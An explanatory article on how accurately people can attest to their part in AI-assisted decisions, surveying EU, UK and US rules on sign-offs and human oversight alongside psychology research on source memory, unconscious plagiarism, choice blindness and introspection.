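# Can people accurately attest to their role in AI-assisted decisions?

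## What people state when they sign off on AI-assisted work, and which rules require it

A sign-off, also called an attestation, is a person's formal statement about their part in a piece of work or a decision. People make it with a signature, a click or a written declaration. Others then rely on it, such as the next doctor who opens the record, the judge who reads the brief or the job applicant who wants to know who turned them down. Long before artificial intelligence (AI), physicians signed notes that typists prepared, and senior lawyers signed briefs that juniors wrote. Software now drafts many of those notes and briefs, ranks applicants and proposes diagnoses. Lawmakers, courts and employers have responded by asking people to confirm that a human reviewed, decided or wrote the result. The accuracy of these confirmations depends a good deal on exactly what the person is confirming, which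 the wording often leaves unclear.

### One signature, four parts

Suppose a family doctor uses an AI scribe, a program that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. For a patient with chest pain, the draft contains a history, examination findings, a likely diagnosis of inflamed rib cartilage, and a plan to take painkillers and come back if the pain gets worse. The doctor reads the draft, corrects one dose, deletes a sentence and clicks "sign". A standard line appears under the note, to the effect that the doctor has reviewed this AI-assisted text and that it reflects the doctor's own clinical judgement.

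The click and the line together contain up to four parts. The source claim is about which ideas and words came from the doctor and which came from the AI. The influence claim is about how far the AI changed the decision. The phrase about the doctor's own judgement implies a strong version of this claim, that the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis and plan without the draft. The review claim is that the doctor checked the AI's output. The fourth part is an acceptance of responsibility, in which the doctor agrees to answer for the note. Like a promise, it is neither accurate nor inaccurate. A doctor can accept responsibility for a note without reading it, and a medical board can still hold the doctor to it.

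Claims about source, influence and review can be true or false. To score them, self-reports must be compared with ground truth, meaning an independent record of what happened, and each kind of claim needs a different record.

The obvious record to check the source claim against is the version history, which contains the AI's first draft, the signed note and every edit in between. A program can compare the texts and work out what share of the words the doctor typed. It is harder to trace who supplied the ideas. If the recording of the examination includes the doctor telling the patient that the pain probably comes from the rib cartilage, the diagnosis was the doctor's, even though the AI wrote the sentence. If the recording includes nothing like that, the AI may have supplied the diagnosis, or the doctor may have thought of it silently before seeing it on the screen.

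The influence claim is harder to verify because it concerns a decision that never took place. Let D₁ be the decision the doctor makes with the draft on the screen, and D₀ the decision the same doctor would have made about the same patient without it. The strong influence claim is that D₁ = D₀, but only D₁ ever happens. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can get around it in part by providing the AI in a random half of many consultations and comparing the halves, which yields an average effect. But an average can hide changes in individual decisions. If the AI turned ten referrals in every hundred cases into non-referrals and ten non-referrals into referrals, the referral rate would stay the same although twenty decisions had changed. Another approach is to have the doctor record a decision before seeing the AI's version and use it as a stand-in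 for D₀. This gives a comparison for the individual case, but an imperfect one, because a doctor who knows that advice is coming may think less hard the first time, or may later defend the first answer simply because they wrote it down.

To verify a doctor's claim to have reviewed a note, the record would have to show what the doctor opened, for how long, and what they compared it with. Timing data can disprove a review more easily than prove one. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word note takes two and a half minutes to read, so a signature fifteen seconds after the note was opened rules out a full reading. If the signature comes after three minutes, the doctor may have checked the note carefully or may have been doing something else, such as taking a phone call. A stricter test is to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewer catches, though this measures how well a person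 checks in general and is weak evidence of how well they checked a particular note.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, affects both the influence claim and the review claim. It involves no dishonesty. The doctor in the example might read every line, find nothing to object to, and sign in good faith, yet never have asked whether the chest pain could be cardiac because the draft already attributed it to something else.

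### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches some of its heaviest duties to what it calls high-risk systems. These are either stand-alone systems in fields listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act splits the duties between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation or person that uses it under its own authority, such as a bank or an employer.

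Article 14, headed "Human oversight", is mostly a design rule rather than a requirement that a human approve each decision. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The article does not require a signed statement that anyone used these abilities or that the output left the overseer's judgement unchanged.

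The same article names automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for decisions that people make. This is a modest goal, since a person can know about the tendency in general and still fail to notice it in a particular case. The paragraph does not require anyone to measure whether a particular recruiter or caseworker did over-rely.

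One provision of the Act comes close to requiring a true sign-off. It covers remote biometric identification, where a system might match a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can drop this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, probably where much of the use would occur, if it considers two checks disproportionate. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same entity and to include the person operating the system. It also accepts automatic log entries as a sufficient record of the two verifications, and Article 12 requires the log to identify the people involved. The log therefore shows who confirmed the match, but not whether the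 second person checked it independently or simply agreed with the first.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Police forces that use biometric identification on recorded material must record each use in the police file, and may not make a decision with adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. Outside that case, the person overseeing the system does not have to write anything about an individual decision.

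The logging duties concern the system more than the person using it. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A hiring tool's log, for example, might contain the score it gave an applicant and the time it gave it. Article 12 does not explicitly require the log to record what the human did next, except for remote biometric identification.

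Two less prominent provisions of the Act also address AI's influence on decisions. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III field can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider makes this claim in advance, about the whole product. It must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities should be able to request it, as confirmed in the recitals of the 2026 amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 86 lets people adversely affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. To answer truthfully, the deployer has to know what that role was, but when a human adopted the system's recommendation, the deployer will often have little evidence besides that human's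 account.

Few deployers need to give such accounts yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same dates from the new Article 113. According to the recitals, late technical standards and slow national preparation had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. Systems already on the EU market before the new date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer who buys a CV-ranking tool today may therefore use it for years without Articles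 14 and 26 applying.

### Public-interest text that a human has reviewed

A different part of the Act already applies, and it does depend on a review claim. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Examples include a newspaper site's AI summary of a report on a town council decision and a weather service's AI-generated storm warning. The label is a simple source claim. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A reader who sees no label cannot tell whether a person wrote the text or an AI wrote it and a person checked it.

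In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) defines human review fairly strictly, as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that authority in practice. Spell-checking, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and quick approval without real engagement do not qualify. In the guidelines' example, a publisher must label articles that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human editor looks over the grammar. If an AI tool makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption from labelling no longer applies, so a claim of review covers only one particular version of the text.

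The evidence asked of publishers is much less demanding than the definition. They can demonstrate compliance through the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026). Signatories who want to use the exemption commit to a policy on human review or editorial control (European Commission, 2026). The policy must name the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, give their contact details, and outline the staff and organisational measures that ensure adequate review before publication. Under the Code, this "does not entail having to document individual instances of human review", though signatories may record more about the review or the AI's role. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

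An authority that asks a signatory about one article can obtain evidence that a procedure existed and that somebody answers for the result, but it may find no record that anyone checked that article. There are reasons not to require such a record: newsrooms publish a great deal every day, logging every edit would be costly for a small publisher, and the Code is meant to protect editorial independence and journalistic sources. But the exemption rests on the claim that someone reviewed the article, and that claim can't be checked against a record unless the publisher keeps one voluntarily.

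The Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged it adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Publishers that have not signed must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. Fines for breaching Article 50 go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a more lenient formula for small firms. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that where a company is the deployer, the employees who work under its instructions are not separate deployers. The company therefore asserts that a review took place, based on what an employee tells it.

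### Decisions about individuals in EU and UK data protection law

A statement that a human took part matters more in data protection law than in the AI Act, because it determines whether a set of rules applies at all. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of an online credit application. Organisations may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

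Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it applies if a loan officer just stamps the score but not if the officer takes a real part in the refusal. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advise organisations to record, in the impact assessment they prepare for risky processing, how far and at what stage a human takes part. That record describes the planned process, so it does not show what the loan officer did in a particular case.

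The EU's Court of Justice moved the test closer to actual influence in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The court held that a score one company produces can itself be the automated decision when the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. A bank employee may well have been involved between the score and the refusal, but the pattern across many applications was what mattered, and an outsider can check such a pattern without asking the employee.

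The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced Article 22. By default, they allow an organisation to take significant decisions by solely automated means if it provides safeguards, with tighter conditions where the decision draws on special category data such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* follow the same scheme for police and other law enforcement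 bodies.

The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the outcome. An organisation that can say a human was meaningfully involved owes none of these under the automated-decision rules. It therefore has a reason to believe its own staff when they report that they considered each case. The rejected applicant could challenge that report, but may never learn that an algorithm had ranked them. The Act does not prescribe a form for the claim or require a certificate or a log of the reviewer's work. That leaves the general accountability principle, under which organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply.

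More detailed criteria are being prepared but do not seem to be final yet. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and its consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) treats a decision as solely automated where there is no meaningful human involvement. The accompanying draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO also found employers describing tools as decision support when the tools were making the decisions in practice.

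By mid-November 2026 there was no sign of a final version, so UK organisations have to apply the statutory phrase with only a draft to explain it. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps (ADM stands for automated decision-making). A statutory code of practice will follow the guidance. Regulations requiring the ICO to prepare the code came into force on 12 May, and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected it before the end of the year, but the ICO was still collecting evidence for it in October, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

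### Signatures in medicine

The doctor with the AI scribe is subject to rules that lawmakers wrote for human helpers. In the United States, federal conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients require the person responsible for a service to authenticate each entry in the record, in writing or electronically, with the date and time. Under Medicare's instructions to its auditors, the scribe does not have to sign, and the treating physician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. By signing, the physician accepts responsibility and makes a claim about the note's content. Auditors are not concerned with who composed the sentences, so the signature includes no claim about the note's source unless the hospital adds one.

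Signing an entry implies that the physician reviewed it, though mostly without saying so. Federal guidance to hospital inspectors rejects systems in which physicians authenticate entries they cannot view, such as those not yet transcribed. It also does not count a physician's failure to object within a set time as a signature. Both rules secure the physician's opportunity to read the note, which is about as much as a rule on signatures can do.

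Imaging rules go further, for reasons that predate AI. The radiologist who interprets a scan must sign the report. When a trainee has prepared and signed the interpretation, Medicare pays the senior physician only if that physician states that they personally reviewed both the image and the trainee's interpretation, and either agree with the interpretation or have edited it. Medicare requires this statement because a countersignature alone proved too ambiguous to pay for. If a radiologist signs alone, Medicare assumes that they performed the interpretation personally. That assumption was safe when the only other possible author was a trainee, who would also have signed, but an AI program that drafts the findings leaves no signature.

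California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, regulates health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide medical necessity, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The statute also forbids the tool to supplant the provider's decision-making. An insurer that declares compliance therefore claims that the physician considered the file (a review claim) and comes close to claiming that the physician, not the tool, made the decision (an influence claim).

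Proof of the physician's review is also limited here. An older rule requires denial letters to the treating provider to give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible, and state regulators may inspect the software. The bill does not require a record of how long the physician spent on the file or what they thought before seeing the software's recommendation. Assembly Bill 3030, a companion law from the same year, requires clinics to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, an exception similar to the EU's exemption for reviewed text.

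### Certifications in court

Lawyers have the most developed practice of signing for other people's words. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an attorney, or a party without one, to sign every pleading and motion. By presenting the paper to the court, the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, formed after an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", it has no improper purpose, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and its factual assertions have or are likely to have evidentiary support. Rule 11 therefore relies on a review claim. Courts judge that claim by an objective standard, so a lawyer who checked nothing violates the rule even if they sincerely believed the filing was sound. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court treated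 the duty as a personal one that the signer cannot delegate.

Rule 11 allows a lawyer to file a brief written entirely by AI, provided the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable. The filing includes no evidence of that inquiry, and the lawyer has to account for it only if an opponent or the judge challenges it. Citations are unusual because a third party can test part of the review claim from the filing alone, by checking whether the cited cases exist. An invented case is strong evidence that nobody looked it up, but a brief with only genuine citations is much weaker evidence that somebody checked them.

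Federal law (28 U.S.C. § 1746) allows a witness to replace a sworn affidavit with a signed and dated statement, made under penalty of perjury, that the contents are "true and correct". An expert who declares in this way that a report contains their own opinions is making a source claim, and perhaps an influence claim, and faces a criminal penalty for lying. Perjury requires wilfully stating something one does not believe, so an expert who honestly misremembers which paragraphs an AI drafted, or who sincerely but wrongly thinks the AI made no difference, has not committed it. The threat of punishment deters lying, but it can reduce honest errors only by making experts more careful.

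The American Bar Association addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which is advisory because the states set the binding rules of conduct. The opinion warns lawyers against relying on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification, which varies with the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has an AI summarise a large set of contracts need not necessarily reread them all if the lawyer earlier tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is sensible, but it means two lawyers can both truthfully say they verified the output when one read everything and the other read a sample. The opinion also says a lawyer should consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as an assessment of how the litigation is likely to end, but lawyers can do so only if they notice the influence.

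In 2023, after lawyers in New York filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, some judges decided that Rule 11 needed reinforcement, and their orders require different things. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to file a certificate at the start of a case, stating either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Because the certificate comes before the filings, it is closer to a promise than a report. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing and certify that they had verified every citation. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade required the most detail about the source of the text, with lawyers having to name the program and identify the specific portions it had helped to draft.

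Vaden's version is the most informative and probably the hardest to comply with accurately, because after several rounds of rewriting a lawyer may no longer know which sentences came from the program. The scope of Baylson's version is unclear because his order refers to artificial intelligence in general, and ordinary legal search engines and word processors contain some. Many lawyers objected that Rule 11 already covered the issue and that special certificates would discourage legitimate use. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate for its whole circuit in November 2023 and dropped the plan the following June, after mostly critical comments. Since then, some courts have asked for disclosure, some for verification, some for both, and many for only the ordinary signature.

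### Claims and proof by regime

| Regime | Claim relied on | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | No claim by the overseer about a single decision; the organisations answer for the ability to oversee | Suitable design, competent overseers, system logs kept for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), remote biometric identification | Review claim by two people | Separate verification and confirmation; the log identifies both people |
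| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) exemption (since 2 August 2026) | Review claim and acceptance of responsibility | Under the Code of Practice, a review policy and a named responsible person or organisation; no record of individual reviews |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Influence claim: the decision did not rest solely on the automated output | No set form; the organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
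| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (since 5 February 2026) | Review and influence claims, joined in "meaningful human involvement" | No set form; assessors must consider the extent of profiling |
| US rules on clinical notes | Acceptance of responsibility, with an implied review claim | Signature or electronic authentication, date and time |
| US rules on imaging reports | Acceptance of responsibility; an explicit review claim where a trainee read the scan | Signature; for trainee readings, a statement of personal review |
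| California SB 1120 | Review claim and a near-influence claim: a licensed professional decided | Name of the professional in denial letters to providers; software open to inspection |
| Rule 11 | Review claim and acceptance of responsibility | Signature; evidence of the inquiry only if someone challenges it |
| Declaration under penalty of perjury | Whatever the declaration states, including source and influence claims | Signed and dated statement; perjury depends on what the signer believed |
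| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Review claim | None filed; verification in proportion to tool and task |
| Court orders on AI use | Source claim, review claim or both | Signed certificate or disclosure; in Judge Vaden's order, the program and the passages |

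## What psychology established about self-report before generative AI

Under most of these rules, the main evidence of the human's part is the signer's own account. Psychologists were testing similar accounts decades before generative AI. Memory researchers studied the kind of judgement behind a source claim, and social psychologists studied the kind behind an influence claim. The findings on source mostly agree, but those on influence have been disputed since 1977, and recent results make the pessimistic view look less secure than its reputation suggests.

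### How people work out where an idea came from

A person can remember an idea well and still be wrong about who had it. The standard account of such mistakes is the source monitoring framework, described in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). It starts from the claim that memories usually include no record of their source, so people have to infer it each time.

Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, describe how people judge where a memory came from. During an event, memory stores some of its features, such as sights, sounds, place, time, feelings and passing thoughts. When some of those features later come back, the person compares them with what memories from each possible source are usually like. Memories of imagined events tend to contain less visual and spatial detail and more traces of mental effort than memories of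 perceived events. A doctor will therefore tend to claim a diagnosis she remembers puzzling over and credit the AI with one she remembers seeing appear on the screen.

Most of these judgements are fast. If a mistake would have serious consequences, people are more likely to slow down and look for other evidence. They may realise, for example, that a vivid memory of talking to a colleague at a party must be wrong because the colleague was abroad that week. But memories from different sources share features, and sometimes a memory fits two sources equally well. People then rely on weaker cues, such as familiarity and fluency (the ease with which something reads or comes to mind). People can mistake fluency for a sign that they produced something themselves, according to *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with chatbots. People also guess from plausibility.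 *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of readers who decide that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. A lawyer who assumes that they wrote the elegant paragraph and the program wrote the clumsy one is guessing in the same way.

The same process produces correct and incorrect attributions, so a mistaken one need not feel any different. Johnson and Mitchell list conditions that make errors more likely, including divided attention, little time to judge, lax standards and sources that resemble each other. The framework does not predict errors in every situation, though. Vague memories can be enough to identify a source when the sources leave different traces. In the experiment in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, many correct source judgements came from participants who had no detailed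 recollection and only a vague sense of knowing the item.

### Unconscious plagiarism and overclaimed shares

Brown and Murphy (1989) studied cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, in the laboratory. This happens when people mistake someone else's idea for their own. Participants in a group took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each then tried to recall their own answers, and afterwards to produce new ones that nobody had given. Participants took someone else's idea for their own in 3 to 9 percent of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

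The three tasks became the standard design, according to *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm* (Landau and Marsh, 1997). The recall task more closely resembles a sign-off, because a participant who lists a partner's answer as their own has made a false claim about its source, whereas one who offers an old answer as new has failed to notice that they had met it before.

Plagiarism rates depend heavily on the material. In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" finding words in letter puzzles, then tried to recall their own words and find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants. The rate also changed with the delay before the test and with how deeply people had processed the words. Landau and Marsh also used puzzles, and their participants misattributed large proportions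 of the material, according to Zindulka and colleagues. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini's *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* tested the effect of similarity more directly. In its three studies, perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people recalled the ideas all affected how often they claimed other people's answers. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of such work, concluded that source monitoring was the most plausible explanation.

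*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* reports the result closest to working on an AI draft. After a session of generating ideas, participants imagined some of the ideas and thought of improvements to others. A week later, they recalled other people's ideas as their own twice as often if they had improved them. It made no difference whether they had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older adult's, so the effect does not seem to come from personal relevance. A possible explanation under the framework is that working on an idea leaves the traces of mental effort that people normally associate with having had it. If that is right, the careful editing a reviewer should do makes it harder to remember later who wrote what.

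In later experiments, people who were asked to recall their partner's ideas instead of their own credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas, so vanity alone does not explain these errors. A lawyer listing the passages that a program drafted, as Judge Vaden's order requires, could therefore credit the program with sentences the lawyer wrote.

Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked about shares of joint work rather than single ideas. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, 37 married couples separately marked how far each spouse was responsible for 20 activities, such as making breakfast and causing arguments. For 27 of the couples, the two spouses' shares added up to more than 100%, so at least one spouse was claiming too much. They overclaimed responsibility even for arguments, where it is hard to see what they would gain. Ross and Sicoly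 argued that people overclaim because they recall their own contributions more easily. The wording of the question also mattered. Former students gave a thesis supervisor more credit when asked about the supervisor's contribution than when asked about their own.

By the same logic, a doctor should remember the dose they corrected better than the forty lines they left alone. But adding up claimed shares only exposes an error when two people each claim a share. If the doctor says they wrote 80% of a note and an AI wrote the rest, there is no second claim to add, so someone would have to check the version history.

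### Naming the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known critique of people's claims about what influenced them, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They reviewed earlier experiments and added several small ones of their own. In one, 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

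In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name, for example, a detergent. The relevant pairs raised the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. Students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For some target words, many more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected.

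People also reported being influenced by things that had not affected them. Students who read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* were sure that a description of a messy crib had added to its emotional impact, but readers of a version without the description were just as moved. An experiment on anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, is a closer parallel to AI advice. Sixty students estimated the average behaviour of participants in three studies, some after hearing what one participant had done. This information strongly affected their estimates in some cases and had no effect in others, but students said they had relied on it moderately in every case.

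Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, outsiders who know only the outline of the situation should be able to explain the choice as accurately as the person who made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a task much like a recruiter's, in which women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants then rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations were −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Observers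 who never saw the file were about equally accurate on all four ratings, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence.

A study by Goethals and Reckman (1973) bears on the claim "I would have decided the same anyway". They recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put like-minded students into a discussion with a well-prepared confederate who argued the opposite side, and many students changed their minds. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had supported busing and been persuaded against it recalled, on average, having opposed it from the start. In the chest-pain example, people who misremember D₀ in this way will compare D₁ with the wrong decision and find no difference.

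These experiments have limits as evidence. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations because they expected people to be wrong in them, though their own guesses about what would have an effect were no better than the participants'. They conceded that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Group averages are also weak evidence about individuals. If a cue raises the share of students who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, roughly half of those who say it would have said it anyway, and they are right to deny that the cue changed their answer.

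### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect mistaken self-reports in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the picture they had chosen and asked for their reasons. Three times per participant, the experimenter used sleight of hand and a hidden second card to give them the face they had rejected instead.

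Participants noticed 46 of 354 such swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they reported noticing only afterwards, the total was at most 26%. Participants were no better at spotting swaps between less similar faces, but they did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose. Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for real choices and those they gave for swapped ones. Some participants cited features that only the face in their hand had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so the real choice sometimes still influenced their explanations.

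Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. Similar experiments have since worked with the taste of jam and the smell of tea, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to financial choices. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a revival of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists cited constantly but no longer pursued as a research programme.

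The concern for sign-offs is that a signer may not notice when a draft differs from what they decided. A doctor might decide on a referral during the consultation, then sign an AI-written note that says "no referral needed" and be ready to explain sincerely why none was needed. But people choosing between two strangers' faces have nothing at stake, while a doctor has both training and a patient's safety as reasons to notice. The experiment also doesn't show whether people knew their reasons when they chose. Someone may choose for a reason they could have stated correctly, then lose track of it once they are holding the wrong photograph.

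### The case for introspection

Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of how polarised views on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. If they think aloud during a task, saying what passes through their minds without explaining it, their words are usable data. If they are asked later, they have to retrieve the information, and some of it will be missing. If they are asked why they did something, or how they generally do it, they may have to infer an answer because they never had the information in mind.

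On this view, many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants failed because they were asked the wrong question. Shoppers who compared fabrics never attended to position, so they had nothing to report about it. Newell and Shanks (2014) went further in a critical review of research on unconscious influences, arguing that shoppers who inspect the pairs in order, and switch to the current pair if it seems at least as good as the previous one, will often choose the rightmost pair. These shoppers choose it because it seems best, so when they cite quality they fairly report the immediate cause, even though position explains the pattern across shoppers. Other critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes to which people supposedly lack access, and that some of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data found clear evidence that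 people did have some access.

The strongest recent evidence for this side is Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and in a third they were films. In the simplest model of such a choice, each option has a value

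V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x is how well the option does on an attribute and w is the weight the person gives that attribute. The person picks the option with the higher V. Many people take shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute only, and earlier research had gone wrong by assuming that everyone used the full sum. Only 40% of these participants did. Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices, worked out the weights and shortcuts that best explained them, and compared these with what the person reported.

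The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the home studies and 0.57 for films. Around half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with 17% by chance. The 147 decision scientists who predicted the correlation for homes guessed 0.44 on average, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

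High accuracy alone would not refute Nisbett and Wilson, who expected people to be right about plausible causes, and the size of a home is a very plausible reason for renting it. Their stricter standard for self-knowledge was that people do better than an informed observer. Morris and colleagues applied it by showing each observer all the choices one participant had made and paying for accurate guesses about that person's weights. The participants still did better than the observers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is good evidence of private knowledge, but it might not all be introspection. Someone who has always hated traffic noise knows that before the first trial and could report it without observing their own thinking. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson had suggested controlling for this by asking people for their weights before they see the cases.

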